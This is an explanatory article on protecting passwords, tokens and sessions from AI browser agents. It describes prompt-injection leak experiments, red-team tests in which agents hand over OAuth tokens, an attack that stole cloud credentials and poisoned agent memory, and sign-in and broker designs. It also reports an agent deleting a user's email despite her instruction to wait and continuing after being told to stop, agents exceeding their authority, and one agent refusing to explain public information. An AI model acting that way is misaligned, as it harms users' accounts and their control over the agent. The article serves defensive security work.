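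These experiments used six models, all now old, so the exact rates won't apply to current ones. Five of the six leaked far more often after rewording. The exception was Mistral 7B, which had already leaked in 26% of trials before the rewording. The consumer version of ChatGPT did much better than GPT-4o did through OpenAI's programming interface. The token didn't appear in ChatGPT's replies in any of the 48 valid trials, though the researchers didn't check for leaks outside the replies. They couldn't determine whether the difference came from a different model, a filter or something else in the product.

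A separate model can sometimes detect hidden instructions that the acting model misses. Rahman and Kim asked GPT-4o-mini only to look for instructions to disclose or transmit a secret, and it flagged all 80 reworded pages with no false alarms on clean pages. The same model had leaked the token in 62.5% of trials when asked to summarise the page. The researchers had told the detector what to look for, so its perfect score is a best case.

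### Right advice, too late

The attacker can also talk to the agent directly, for example after taking over the messaging account the user controls it from. Kirk and Daly tested this kind of conversation with OpenClaw agents, which the user can instruct through Telegram.

In one test, Kirk and Daly asked an agent for the OAuth refresh token of a test Gmail account. The agent sent the token through Telegram, then warned that posting it there was a security risk and advised revoking it and generating a new one. The advice was correct, but the agent gave it only after disclosing the token, like the agents that recognised a scam site and submitted the password anyway. Kirk and Daly don't name the model.

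One agent built on Claude acknowledged that it had live credentials in its context and refused to provide code that would expose them. Claude models often noticed when a request seemed malicious, especially after several attempts, and stayed cautious for the rest of the conversation.

That caution depends on the conversation still being in the context. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed to display a token in a window on the user's computer so that it wouldn't appear in Telegram. The researchers, playing an attacker who controlled the Telegram account, then reset the agent, which erased its record of having displayed the token. When they asked for a screenshot, the agent sent one that showed the token. Each request looked fairly harmless when judged separately from the one before it.

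An agent also agreed to move a session cookie. Kirk and Daly asked it to search the social network X, where the user was signed in, but the agent had opened a separate browser profile without the login. It accepted a suggestion to copy the cookies from the user's browser into its own. The attempt failed for technical reasons, and no third party received the cookie. Had it worked, the agent would have extracted a string that the browser keeps from web pages, and the string could then have been copied anywhere.

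Another agent was too cautious and refused to explain how a session token was stored, even though the information was public. It explained after being reminded that the information was public. Kirk and Daly don't report how many times they ran any of these tests, so the results show only that the same kind of agent can refuse in one conversation and disclose in another.

### What a small success rate means

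A success rate of 1% sounds low, and for many risks it would be. But an attacker can try again, and a single success may be enough to steal a credential. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At GPT-5.6 Sol's average of 3.77%, an attacker would have about an even chance after 18 attempts and a 98% chance after 100.

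Real attempts aren't independent, and in the published figures the formula overestimates how often repeated attacks succeed. At 0.6% per attempt, it gives an attacker about a 45% chance of succeeding against Mythos Preview within 100 attempts, but the measured figure was 4.8%. For Opus 4.6 operating a computer without extra safeguards, it predicts near-certain success within 200 attempts, compared with a measured 78.6%. Attacks seem to fail almost every time in some situations and succeed quickly in others. The single-attempt figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker would succeed, and system cards are more useful when they also report success after many attempts.

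Attackers can improve their chances by rewording their instructions. Rahman and Kim wrote five versions of one attack on GPT-4o, with success rates ranging from 0% to 100%. An attacker who picked three of the five at random had a 96% chance of including one that worked. Anyone can pay for access to a commercial model, test wordings on it privately and publish only the one that succeeds, so the user may never see a failed attempt.

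Attackers can also reach many users at once. Suppose an injected review on the kettle's page works on 0.6% of the agents that read it. If 10,000 agents with a credential within reach read the page, the expected number of thefts is 60. That number is the same even if the attempts aren't independent, and the attacker doesn't care which users are affected. A model with a rate of 0.06% would reduce the expected number to six, which would spare 54 users but still give the attacker working credentials.

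Asking users to watch for suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection is not enough to protect their credentials. VentureBeat quotes Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", as saying that it isn't fair to tell ordinary users to do this. In the vault attack, users had little to notice because Comet worked in the background and then reported success.

A user can do more by limiting the agent's access before the errand starts. For the kettle return, that means locking the password manager, blocking the agent from the password manager's website, and using a browser profile signed in to the shop but not to the bank or e-mail account. Instructions hidden in a review could still lead the agent to change the delivery address on the shop account, but the agent couldn't disclose a bank password from a vault it has no way to open.

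## How can an agent sign in to a website without seeing the password?

Software outside the model can enter the password on the login page while the model is paused. The user can type it into a separate form, a password manager can fill it in, or the model can write a placeholder that code replaces with the real password. With any of these methods, an agent returning a kettle could book a collection on the courier's site without seeing the user's password.

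These methods don't protect a password that is already in the chat, as the courier's is. OpenAI now offers "dots", assistants in ChatGPT that keep working between chats. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) notes that OpenAI's protections for logins don't cover a password pasted into the conversation or a document. Users also can't view or delete a dot's individual memories, so they can't check whether it has remembered the password. The user should change the courier's password first and keep the new one out of the chat.

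### The user signs in while the agent waits

ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a remote computer, so it can continue a task after the user's computer is off. At launch, it couldn't sign in to websites. According to the July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it didn't accept credentials or use password managers, and a task would stop if a site required a login. OpenAI added sign-in for some websites on 25 August, according to its *ChatGPT — Release Notes*.

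A later version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes how this works. On the courier's site, the steps would be:

1. ChatGPT reaches the login page and pauses. The user hasn't given it the password yet.
2. A separate review model checks the sign-in request, and the place where the password would go, for signs of phishing. It does this before the user types anything, so it doesn't need the password either.
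3. The user sees the web address and a preview of the sign-in form, and can inspect the live page.
4. The user types the username and password into a secure form, which sends them directly to the remote browser. The model can't read them, but they are now on a computer that OpenAI runs.
5. The login reaches the courier's page, where the courier and any script on the page can read it. If the courier wants a security code, the user enters that too.
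6. The courier's server issues a session cookie. The remote browser keeps the cookie, and ChatGPT resumes the task.

"Directly" means that the password bypasses the model but not OpenAI. OpenAI says that it doesn't store the credentials and, in the release notes, that it doesn't train models on them, but users can't verify either claim.

The review model may catch a fake page that a user in a hurry would miss. But it can make mistakes, and OpenAI's help page gives no figure for how many fakes it catches. When a user types the password from memory, nothing automatically compares the page's address with a saved one, so it is worth reading the address in the preview before typing.

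A separate setting controls which websites the cloud browser may open. By default, ChatGPT asks before it visits a new site. The user can instead let ChatGPT review each address and ask only about those that seem unsafe, or allow every site, which OpenAI doesn't recommend. The user can also block individual sites, such as their bank's.

Sign-in didn't always work at first. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* describes a trial the day after the release. The reviewer couldn't get sign-in to work in Safari on a Mac, and some sites' security measures blocked the login. On an iPhone, the form worked on a site with a simple username and password. Another site showed a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs, and the reviewer had to take control of the remote browser to solve it.

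Taking control of the remote browser to sign in may weaken the protection. OpenAI states that the model can't see a login entered in the secure form, but it makes no such statement on its help page about text the user types while in control. When both options are available, it is safer to enter the password in the form and take control only for the CAPTCHA.

Since 2 December 2026, dots have also been able to sign in with saved logins once the user approves. Xcelcor reports that a login can come from a connected 1Password vault, the password manager on the user's phone, or OpenAI's ChatGPT Password Manager. OpenAI's statement that it doesn't store credentials is about the secure form and may not cover ChatGPT Password Manager, which saves logins. Xcelcor found no help page for that product and couldn't tell readers how to remove a login from it.

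### A password manager fills in the form

1Password has published a much more detailed account of its design. It first offered to fill in logins for agents in October 2025 (1Password's announcement), in an early version for customers of Browserbase, which runs browsers for agents. In July 2026, *1Password for Claude* (Cohen and Culea, 2026) introduced a version for Anthropic's Claude that works in the user's own browser on a Mac.

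The steps below come from 1Password's description of the design.

| Step | What happens | Who can read the password |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing, done once | 1Password checks the Claude app's code signature, and the user confirms the connection. | 1Password's software |
| Request | Claude asks for a login to the courier's site and may give a reason. | 1Password's software |
| Approval | 1Password shows the request and a matching login. The user can approve it, choose another or refuse. | 1Password's software |
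| Transfer | The 1Password app sends the login to its browser extension through an encrypted channel. | The app and the extension, but nothing between them |
| Filling | Claude stops reading the page. The extension fills in the login and submits it. | The extension, the page and any script on the page |
| Check | The extension confirms that the form went through. If it didn't, the extension clears the boxes. | The extension and, after a successful submission, the courier |
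| Return | Claude learns only whether the login succeeded and starts reading the page again. | The courier and, for a limited time, the extension |

The user confirms each approval with biometrics, such as a fingerprint. If a hidden instruction makes Claude ask for the user's bank login, the user still has to approve the request. 1Password treats everything in the request as an unproven claim and displays it as plain text, so a persuasive reason isn't enough to release a password. A careless user might still approve, but the extension would fill the bank login only on a page that matches the bank's saved address.

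The extension keeps an approved login encrypted in memory and never writes it to disk. It deletes the login when Claude signals that the task is complete, when the browser closes, or after nine hours at most. These measures don't protect against malware already running with the user's privileges, which 1Password lists as an accepted risk.

Claude receives each approved login's title, username or email address, and saved websites. A user who titles a login "Courier, PIN 4471" would therefore disclose the PIN to the model.

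While 1Password fills in the form, the password is briefly in the page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Claude for Chrome could read a password there even when it was displayed as dots, so the protection depends on Anthropic's software not reading the page during that time. 1Password's signature check can verify that the app is Anthropic's, but not that the software stops reading when it should.

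#### Locking the rest of the vault

An agent that controls the browser might also try to operate the password manager, as Comet did in the PleaseFix attack. 1Password now has an Agentic Mode that hides the extension's interface when a compatible agent takes control, and limits the agent to the logins that the user approved for the task. Cohen and Culea write that the mode works even for users who haven't connected 1Password to Claude, and that it supports some other agents. The mode presumably wouldn't turn on for an agent that the extension doesn't recognise.

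According to 1Password's setup guide, the lock also prevents the user from signing in to other sites with the extension until they close Claude's group of tabs. Elsewhere, 1Password describes the lock as limited to the tab that the agent controls.

As of August 2026, the same guide listed other limits. The integration could fill in usernames, passwords and one-time codes, but not passkeys, and buttons such as "Sign in with Google" might not work. The lack of passkey support matters because passkeys resist phishing well. If the courier accepted only passkeys, the user would have to sign in personally.

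If 1Password doesn't suggest the right login, the guide tells the user to edit the entry so that its saved address matches the login page. This is safe only after the user has confirmed that the page is genuine.

#### The same service in someone else's cloud

In October 2026, 1Password (2026) announced similar integrations for other agents, including Meta's Muse, Grok Bot, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Work and dots. The user still approves each request on their own device, and 1Password fills in the form without giving the password to the model.

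The password travels further when the agent's browser is in the cloud. With Claude on a Mac, the password goes from one program on the user's computer to another and then to the courier, without passing through Anthropic's systems. ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on OpenAI's computers, so the password has to reach one of them before it can be entered on the courier's page. The model doesn't see the password in either case, but with ChatGPT's cloud browser the user is also trusting the OpenAI computer that runs it.

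1Password also notes that it may ask for approval more often with some integrations than with others. Users who rely on a prompt for every login should check this for each agent they connect.

### Code replaces a placeholder

Developers who build their own agents can keep a password from the model without a password manager. Browser Use, an open-source framework for browser agents, lets the model refer to a secret by name:

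1. The developer gives the program the courier's password, a name for it such as `courier_password`, and the domains where the program may use it. The program can read the password, and so can anyone with access to the file where the developer saved it.
2. The framework tells the model the name but not the value.
3. On the login page, the model writes an instruction to type `courier_password` into the password box.
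4. Ordinary code compares the page's address with the approved domains. If they match, it replaces the name with the real password.
5. The browser types the password into the page, where the courier and any script on the page can read it.
6. Before the next page's text goes to the model, the code looks for the real password and puts the name back in its place.

This method works when no one is at the keyboard, such as when a program checks parcels overnight. But no one approves each login, so the password's safety depends on the list of domains and the code that enforces it. For compatibility with older programs, Browser Use has also accepted secrets without a domain list, and it will then fill them in on any site the agent can visit.

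A domain check doesn't limit which box the password goes into. Suppose the agent is signed in to the shop and has a placeholder for the shop's password. An attacker could plant a review that tells the agent to write the placeholder in a public comment. The shop's domain is on the approved list, so the code would insert the real password, and the agent would publish it. The developer can reduce this risk by allowing the replacement only in password boxes on the login page.

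#### The flaw in the domain check

In May 2025, a public vulnerability record, CVE-2025-47241, described a way to bypass Browser Use's list of allowed domains. A web address can include a username before the name of the site. Browser Use's code could treat that username as the site name, so an attacker could write an address that appeared to be on the list but led to a different server. An agent that followed the link could then have entered a secret there.

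The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.1.45, so anyone running an earlier version should update. The mistake is easy to repeat because web addresses have several optional parts, and home-made code may not handle them all. A safer check uses the site name that the browser worked out from the address, and runs immediately before the password is entered, in case the site has redirected the agent since the last check.

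A password manager's code could contain a similar bug, but the manager would normally ask the user before filling in the login, giving them a chance to notice the wrong address. 1Password lists Browser Use as a partner for its new service, so developers may eventually be able to add that approval step.

### When a tool asks for a secret

Agents also need credentials for tools that aren't websites. For example, a courier might offer a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server for booking collections. Partway through a task, the server may request information from the user, such as a preferred collection time or an API key. MCP's term for this is elicitation.

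Since its revision of November 2025, the protocol's specification has provided two ways to make the request, with different rules for secrets.

| | Form | Web page |
|---|---|---|
| What the user sees | Boxes inside the agent's own program | A link that opens in a browser |
| Where the answer goes | Through the agent's program to the tool server | Straight to the website |
| Suitable for | A collection time, a parcel's weight or a preference | Passwords, API keys, access tokens and payment details |
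| Can the agent's program read the answer? | Yes | No, if the program follows the rules |

A server that needs a secret from the user must send them to a web page rather than ask for it in a form. The agent's program must show the full address, get the user's consent before opening it, and open it so that neither the program nor the model can read what the user types. The program receives the user's agreement to open the page, which doesn't confirm that they finished signing in.

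The previous version, from June 2025, had only forms and barred servers from requesting sensitive information. Servers therefore had no approved way to request an API key during a task, so some developers would have asked users to put the key in a configuration file, and many keys leak from such files.

A dishonest server can ignore the rule. It could label a box "account reference" and use the help text to ask for an API key, and the agent's program might not recognise this as a request for a secret. Users can protect themselves by never typing a credential into a form that a tool displays inside the agent's program. The web page can also be fake, so the user still needs to check its address. Even if the page is genuine, the operator of the tool server may receive and store the key, although the model does not see it.

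### Can the model see the password anyway?

The claim that the model never sees the password comes from the companies that sell these products. MacStories tested whether OpenAI's sign-in worked but didn't test whether the password stayed hidden. The companies' descriptions plausibly explain how the password gets to the login page, but they don't rule out that the password, or something equally useful, reaches the model later.

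#### Pages that repeat what the user typed

A badly built site might display the new password in a welcome message or include it in the address of the next page, and the agent would then read it as ordinary page content. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* states that after 1Password fills in a login, it checks that no credentials were exposed on the page. 1Password's more technical description mentions only that it checks that the form went through and, after a failure, clears every value it filled in. The description also states that once a password is submitted, the site has it and 1Password can't control what happens next. Users therefore shouldn't rely on the check to catch a password that the site repeats.

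OpenAI handles information from websites according to the user's data settings. If the courier's page displayed the password after the user entered it, the password would presumably count as website content, and the promises about the secure form might not cover it.

Browser Use's code would replace a repeated password with the password's name, but only where the characters match exactly. In a web address, `@` may appear as `%40`, and a simple search would then miss a password that contains `@`.

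#### Screenshots

Many agents read pages as images, which can expose a password if the page has a "show password" button or leaves the characters visible while the user types. Replacing text in the page's code doesn't change the image. Developers who use placeholders should turn off screenshots during login or cover the password box before taking one. 1Password has Claude stop reading the page altogether, which avoids the problem if the pause covers images as well as text.

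Other secrets can appear after the login. When a user turns on two-factor authentication, some sites show recovery codes or a QR code for setting up an authenticator app. An agent working on that page can read them, and they may stay valid for years.

#### Failed logins

Failed logins are risky because the password may still be in the form when the agent looks again, so 1Password clears the fields before it reports the failure. OpenAI's help page doesn't describe what its remote browser does after a failed login.

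After a failed sign-in, the user may also be tempted to paste the password into the chat and ask the agent to try it. OpenAI tells users never to do this, and the same advice applies to security codes.

#### One-time codes in an inbox the agent can read

1Password can fill in one-time codes that it generates itself, and OpenAI's form lets the user type in a code. But if the courier emails the code, an agent connected to the user's mailbox can read it. Agents are quite likely to have this access, since OpenAI suggests connecting an email account so that ChatGPT can track a parcel, and its August release let some users start a task automatically whenever a new Gmail message arrives.

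A sign-in code sent by email usually expires within minutes, so it is useful mainly to someone ready to enter it, such as a phisher who already has the password. Password reset links are more dangerous, because an agent that can read the inbox could request a reset, open the link and choose a new password without learning the old one. An authenticator app keeps codes out of the inbox, but the agent may still be able to reset the password. The safest choice for the kettle errand is to leave the mailbox disconnected and give the agent the order number instead.

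#### A test with a worthless password

A user or developer can partly test whether a sign-in method hides the password from the agent. They open a new account on a low-risk site with a long password that they use nowhere else, and let the agent sign in by that method. They then enter a wrong password to see what happens when sign-in fails. Finally, they search the conversation, saved screenshots, logs and any files the agent wrote for both passwords.

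Finding one of them proves that the method leaks, but finding neither is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the user can't search the provider's internal systems and another site may behave differently.

### Who keeps the session?

Even if the agent never sees the password, a successful login leaves behind a session cookie, which is enough to enter the account. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* argues that the session deserves more concern than the password. That is right for an agent in the cloud, because the user types the password once, but the cookie may remain on OpenAI's computer long after the task is finished.

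OpenAI states that the login persists for future tasks until it expires. The courier sets the expiry time. In the MacStories trial, the reviewer signed in to two sites on an iPhone and could then use both sessions from a Mac. The session is therefore tied to the ChatGPT account, not the device. Someone who broke into that account might be able to have the agent act on the courier's site without knowing the user's password for it. The ChatGPT account therefore needs protection at least as strong as that of the accounts the agent can enter.

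With 1Password for Claude, the cookie stays in the user's own browser. Anthropic and 1Password both write that access ends when the task is complete, but they mean access to the saved login. Neither describes signing the user out of the website. The approval prompt only controls use of the password, so if the courier's session is still active the next day, Claude may be able to return to the account without another prompt from 1Password.

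Other safeguards limit what the agent does after signing in. 1Password tells users that an agent may be able to see information and take actions in the account. OpenAI designed ChatGPT to ask the user before making a booking or payment, and Xcelcor reports that the user must take over from a dot for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money.

#### How to end the session

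| Where the agent works | Who stores the session | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's cloud browser, including for dots | OpenAI, on a remote computer | In ChatGPT, open Settings, Cloud browser, Browser data, then Cookies. Clear one site or all of them. |
| The browser built into ChatGPT's desktop app | The app, separately from Chrome | Clear cookies and logins in the app's settings. |
| Claude in Chrome with 1Password | The user's own Chrome profile | Sign out on the website or delete its cookies in Chrome. |
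| Browser Use | The browser profile that the developer chose | Sign out on the website, then delete the profile's saved data. |

The desktop app details come from OpenAI, which also says that a separate Chrome extension can give ChatGPT access to the sessions in the user's normal browser. Clearing the desktop app's cookies wouldn't affect those sessions.

Disconnecting 1Password prevents new logins but doesn't remove a cookie that a site has already issued. Pausing a dot stops its work, but signing it out is a separate step.

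Deleting a cookie removes only that copy. If someone else has copied it, the courier's server may keep accepting theirs until the session expires. Notebookcheck writes that the user can't sign the agent out from the website, but many services have a page that lists active sessions or a button that signs out every device. If the courier has one, the user should sign out there first, which makes all copies of the cookie useless, and then clear the cookies in ChatGPT. Some services can tie a cookie to one device so that a stolen copy fails elsewhere, but the agent on that device could still use it.

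For a single collection, the user should end the session as soon as the courier confirms the booking. Someone who sends parcels every week may prefer to stay signed in. In that case, a courier account with no saved payment card would limit what the agent could spend if a later task went wrong.

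## How can an agent call a service without holding its token?

An agent can send its request to a credential broker, which adds the token and forwards the request to the service. This works for APIs, the interfaces that services offer to other programs, because each request includes its token and there is no login page to fill in. In the kettle errand, a broker can add the tokens for the calendar and the courier. The shop has no API for returns, so its session cookie stays in the browser, where a broker can't protect it.

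### One request, from both ends

Suppose the courier could collect the kettle on Thursday 10 December, and the agent needs to know when the user is busy that day. The agent writes:

```
connection: calendar
method: GET
path: /calendar/v3/calendars/primary/events
      ?timeMin=2026-12-10T08:00:00Z&timeMax=2026-12-10T18:00:00Z
```

Google's calendar service receives:

```
GET /calendar/v3/calendars/primary/events
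    ?timeMin=2026-12-10T08:00:00Z&timeMax=2026-12-10T18:00:00Z
Host: www.googleapis.com
Authorization: Bearer 1/fFAGRNJru1FTz70BzhT3Zg
```

The agent's version contains no token and no host name. The broker supplies both:

1. It looks up `calendar` in its own records, which list the host, the permitted methods and paths, and the token.
2. It checks the request against those records. Here they permit only `GET`, the method for reading, and only on the events of the user's main calendar. The broker would reject a `DELETE` at this point.
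3. It adds the `Authorization` header. If the access token has expired, the broker first uses the refresh token to get a new one.
4. It sends the request over HTTPS to the host in its records.
5. It removes cookies and any copy of the token from the reply, then passes the rest to the agent. A stricter broker could return only the busy hours and leave out what the appointments are for.

The host comes from the broker's records, so an instruction planted in a web page can't send the token elsewhere by naming a different address. But if the service's reply redirects to another address, the broker could repeat the request there with the token attached. To prevent this, the broker has to check the new host or refuse to follow the redirect.

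The token also has to reach the broker without passing through the chat. The broker can run the calendar's OAuth consent process and receive the tokens directly. The courier's API key is already in the chat, so the user should revoke it and enter a new one in the broker's settings. Kenney and colleagues recommend that agent software block anything in a chat message that looks like a key and offer to set up a connection instead.

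### Where the broker runs

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a broker that runs beside the agent. At a healthcare technology company with nine agents built on OpenClaw, an audit found 12 API keys in one agent's `.bashrc`, a file of commands that runs when someone opens a terminal. A second agent kept all its credentials in a file that every program on the machine could read.

Maiti's design puts the agent in one container and the keys in another, called a sidecar. To reach its language model, the agent sends a request to `localhost:8443`, where the sidecar listens. The sidecar adds the API key, forwards the request to Anthropic and returns the reply. It also limits the rate, destination and size of the agent's requests. An attacker who takes over the agent's container finds no keys there, but can send requests through the sidecar until someone ends the takeover.

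Maiti presents the sidecar as part of a target design that follows three generations of hardened virtual machines, the last dated 9 March 2026. The paper's 90 days of results are therefore weak evidence about the sidecar.

A hosted vault keeps the secret on another company's servers. OpenAI offers one to developers who build agents with its Agents API. The developer saves a GitHub token in the vault under the name `GITHUB_TOKEN` and lists `api.github.com` as the only host that may receive it. The agent's code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment on OpenAI's computers, where `GITHUB_TOKEN` contains only a placeholder. The agent can then run this command:

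`curl https://api.github.com/user -H "Authorization: Bearer $GITHUB_TOKEN"`

The request leaves the sandbox with the placeholder in it. A proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token, and GitHub returns the user's account details. If a script prints the variable, only the placeholder appears, so the debug logging that exposes tokens in many agent skills would not expose the real token here.

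The proxy supplies the token only over HTTPS and only to an exact host name. A separate list controls which hosts the sandbox can contact, so a developer can let the agent read a documentation site without that site receiving the token. OpenAI tells developers to put the placeholder, unchanged, in a request header. If the proxy replaces the placeholder only in headers, a planted instruction couldn't publish the token by getting the agent to write the placeholder in a public comment. But the rules in OpenAI's guide cover the host, encryption and port, not the method or path, so the proxy would add the same token to a request to delete a repository as to a request to read one.

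The placeholder doesn't work for services that require a program to sign each request with the secret, because the sandbox doesn't have the secret. For those services, OpenAI advises developers to keep the secret in their own application and give the agent a function to call. Deleting a credential from the vault doesn't revoke the token at GitHub or stop a running session, and only new sessions receive a replacement. After a suspected leak, the developer has to revoke the token at GitHub, cancel the session and put a new token in the vault.

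The third form addresses the risk that one user's agent obtains another user's token. Auth0's *Handling Third-Party Access Tokens Securely in AI Agents* describes the token store of an identity provider, a company that runs sign-in for other companies' applications. The user connects a calendar once, and Auth0 stores the resulting tokens. Auth0 warns against a simple design in which the application requests a token by giving a user's ID. If a programming mistake or a planted instruction changed the ID, the application would receive another user's token, and anyone who broke into the application could collect every user's tokens.

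Auth0's function accepts only the name of the connection, such as the user's Google account. Auth0's software identifies the user from a credential in the current session and releases only that user's token. The function returns the token to the application's code, which adds it to the request. The model doesn't see the token if that code runs outside the model and never prints the token, but the token store can't ensure either condition. Auth0 sells the product, and its article gives no test results.

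| Form | Who holds the token | Who can't read it | Who else can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maiti's sidecar | The sidecar | The model and any program in the agent's container | Administrators with access to the company's secret store |
| OpenAI's hosted vault | OpenAI | The model and any program in the sandbox | The developer who saved it |
| Auth0's token store | Auth0 | Other users' agents, and the model if the application is careful | The application's code |

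In all three cases, the service also receives the token.

### A test of one vault

Kenney and colleagues tested their own company's broker, Corvic Security Vault, on 27 September 2026. They ran two experiments, one with a connection to GitHub and the other with a connection to FRED, a database of economic statistics. In each, a program in the company's sandbox received the connection and ran a fixed set of checks. The researchers wrote down the expected result of each check in advance.

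A test like this has to show that the token reaches the right service and nowhere else. A sandbox with no network connection would leak nothing and appear safe, so the researchers included both a positive control, a request that should succeed, and negative controls, requests that should not carry a token.

- Positive control: the program asked GitHub for the details of its account without supplying a token. GitHub returned them, so the vault must have added the token.
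- Negative controls: the program contacted three echo services, websites that send back a copy of whatever request they receive. The copies contained no authorisation header and nothing shaped like a token. OpenAI's API, for which the program had no connection, rejected a request because it lacked authentication.
- Search of the sandbox: none of the 20 environment variables appeared to hold a secret, and none of 12 common credential files existed. The request that the program prepared for GitHub contained no token before it left the sandbox.
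- Cloud credentials: requests to the addresses where Amazon's and Google's clouds issue credentials to programs got no answer within six seconds.

All 16 security checks had the expected result, but the FRED connection didn't work. The vault put the key in an authorisation header, while FRED requires it in the web address, so FRED replied that the key was missing. Nothing leaked, but the program got no data. If the connection were corrected, the broker would also have to remove the key from logs, because they often record web addresses.

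The echo services received no FRED key, but FRED didn't receive a usable one either, so only the GitHub experiment shows that the vault distinguishes the right destination from the wrong ones. In both experiments, the researchers searched for secrets by their typical patterns, which can miss a key in an unfamiliar format.

Kenney and colleagues list much that they did not test:

- redirects from an approved host to another one;
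- DNS rebinding, in which an attacker changes which computer a host name leads to after the broker has approved it;
- theft of tokens while the vault is refreshing them;
- sessions with MCP servers;
- browser tools;
- an approved service that an attacker has taken over.

They also didn't verify the vault's encryption, the separation between its customers, its audit logs or its controls on administrators. Sixteen checks are too few to establish a failure rate, and none involved a model under attack. The researchers say the most valuable next step is to run a standard prompt-injection benchmark against an agent that uses the vault.

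### Why the sandbox needs no cloud identity of its own

A broker does little good if the agent can open the secret store by another route. Cloud companies let a program use their other services through an identity called a role, so nobody has to save a password on the machine. The program gets temporary credentials for its role from a metadata service at the fixed internal address `169.254.169.254`. Any program on the machine that can send a web request, including an agent's tools, may be able to request those credentials.

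Zenity's AgentCorruption findings, published on 8 October 2026, show what this can lead to on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, for running agents. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *AgentCorruption* that the researchers built a simple agent with a tool for fetching web addresses. In the chat, they asked it to fetch its role's credentials and send them to a server they controlled, and it did. An agent with a tool for running commands did the same.

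The credentials also worked from outside the platform. AgentCore's default role covered every AgentCore agent in the same account and region, so the researchers could:

- download the other agents' code;
- call internal agents that were never meant to be public;
- read users' private conversations;
- retrieve the API keys and OAuth secrets that the agents used for other services.

A broker can't protect secrets if an attacker can read them where they are stored. Even if a company had kept the courier's key out of every prompt and sandbox, someone who chatted with one public agent could have taken it from the store. The researchers also planted entries in other agents' long-term memory, directing the agents to fetch instructions from an outside address before each reply. These entries would remain after the stolen credentials expired within hours.

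Zenity reported the access to credentials on 25 December 2025 and the broad default role on 12 January 2026. In February, AWS moved newly deployed agents to a version of the metadata service that requires two linked requests instead of one. This makes the theft harder, although an agent that can run commands could presumably send both. The default role was still unchanged on 22 June, but by 29 September AWS had removed the role's permissions to call other agents, read private conversations and open the secret store.

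AWS doesn't regard any of this as a vulnerability, and a spokesperson called it "expected and documented behavior". Customers could have attached a narrower role, which would have confined the damage to one agent. But developers who accepted the default role gave each agent access to all the others. AWS eventually narrowed that default.

Zenity (2025) sells a security product for AgentCore, so it has an interest in finding such problems. However, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reached a similar conclusion about AgentCore's starter toolkit. The toolkit's default permissions let one agent compromise every other AgentCore agent in the account, a problem Unit 42 named "Agent God Mode". *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports separate flaws in AgentCore's programming library that could let attackers run commands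 in a sandbox and reach AWS credentials.

The safest sandbox has no cloud role, and its network blocks the metadata address. If an agent needs a role, for example to write its own logs, the role should cover only that agent's resources. In the Corvic test, neither metadata address responded. Maiti's network rules let the company's security-audit agents reach Google's metadata service, so those agents may be able to get a cloud identity without going through the sidecar.

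### A hijacked agent can still use the broker

Hiding a token doesn't prevent misuse. An attacker who controls the agent can book twenty collections at the user's expense without having the courier's API key. The agent requests the bookings, and the broker adds the key because the requests come through an approved connection. Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its authority tricks it into using that authority.

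Kenney and colleagues accept this objection. In their threat ratings, adding a vault lowered the score for a secret pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4. The score for indirect prompt injection fell only from 25 to 12, because that attack can change what the agent does without revealing the secret. The score for connections with too many permissions fell least, from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' judgements of their own product, so the large reductions deserve more doubt than the small ones.

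An agent can also misuse its access without an attacker. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes how Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave an OpenClaw agent access to her e-mail. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. The agent started deleting messages, apparently because the large inbox had filled its context and pushed out her instruction, and it continued after she told it to stop. A broker that permitted deletions would have added the mailbox token to each of those requests.

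The same article describes an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University, in which agents exceeded the authority their users gave them in 19.2% of test runs. That rate depends on the tasks the researchers chose and may not match ordinary use, but it is too high to treat misuse as a rare result of hacking.

A broker also collects many secrets in one place, which makes it worth attacking. In June 2024, Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and applications, detected unauthorised access to the secrets its users stored for their applications and advised them to replace their credentials. Kenney and colleagues cite the incident but note that it doesn't prove the intruder took or used every secret.

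Without a broker, keys usually end up in start-up files, chat histories and project settings, where their owner may forget about them. A company can guard a single store more closely, and after a break-in it knows which credentials to replace. It can also divide the store by giving each agent a sidecar that holds only that agent's keys, so a break-in there exposes fewer keys than one at a company-wide vault. Auth0's check on the user's identity limits what an attacker can take by breaking into an application, but it wouldn't help if someone broke into Auth0.

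### Narrow permissions, fixed rules and approval

The usual defense against misuse is to limit what the broker will do for the agent. Kenney and colleagues recommend separate connections for reading and writing, so that an agent that only tracks parcels can't book anything. In an example from OpenAI's guide, an agent connected to GitHub's MCP server can use only two tools, one for searching reported issues and one for reading them.

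The broker should also check each request against fixed rules in ordinary code, which instructions on a web page cannot override. Besides the host, method and path, the rules can cover the request's contents, the amount of data and what the user is allowed to do. Kenney and colleagues would require a person's approval for transfers, deletions, publication, changes to permissions, bulk exports and expensive calls.

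For the courier, the rules might look like this:

| What the agent requests | Broker's response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The status of the kettle's parcel | Allow | It changes nothing. |
| Every parcel the user has ever sent | Refuse | The errand concerns one parcel. |
| One collection from the user's home, addressed to the shop | Ask the user | It costs money. |
| A second collection during the same errand | Refuse | The user is returning one kettle. |
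| A collection addressed to anyone else | Refuse | The kettle is going back to the shop. |
| A new API key | Refuse | The reply would contain a secret that the broker might not recognise and remove. |

Such a rule would have protected Yue's inbox. Her instruction to wait was text in the agent's context, and the agent apparently lost it. A broker that requires approval for deletions stores that rule in its own settings, so the rule still applies when the agent's context fills up.

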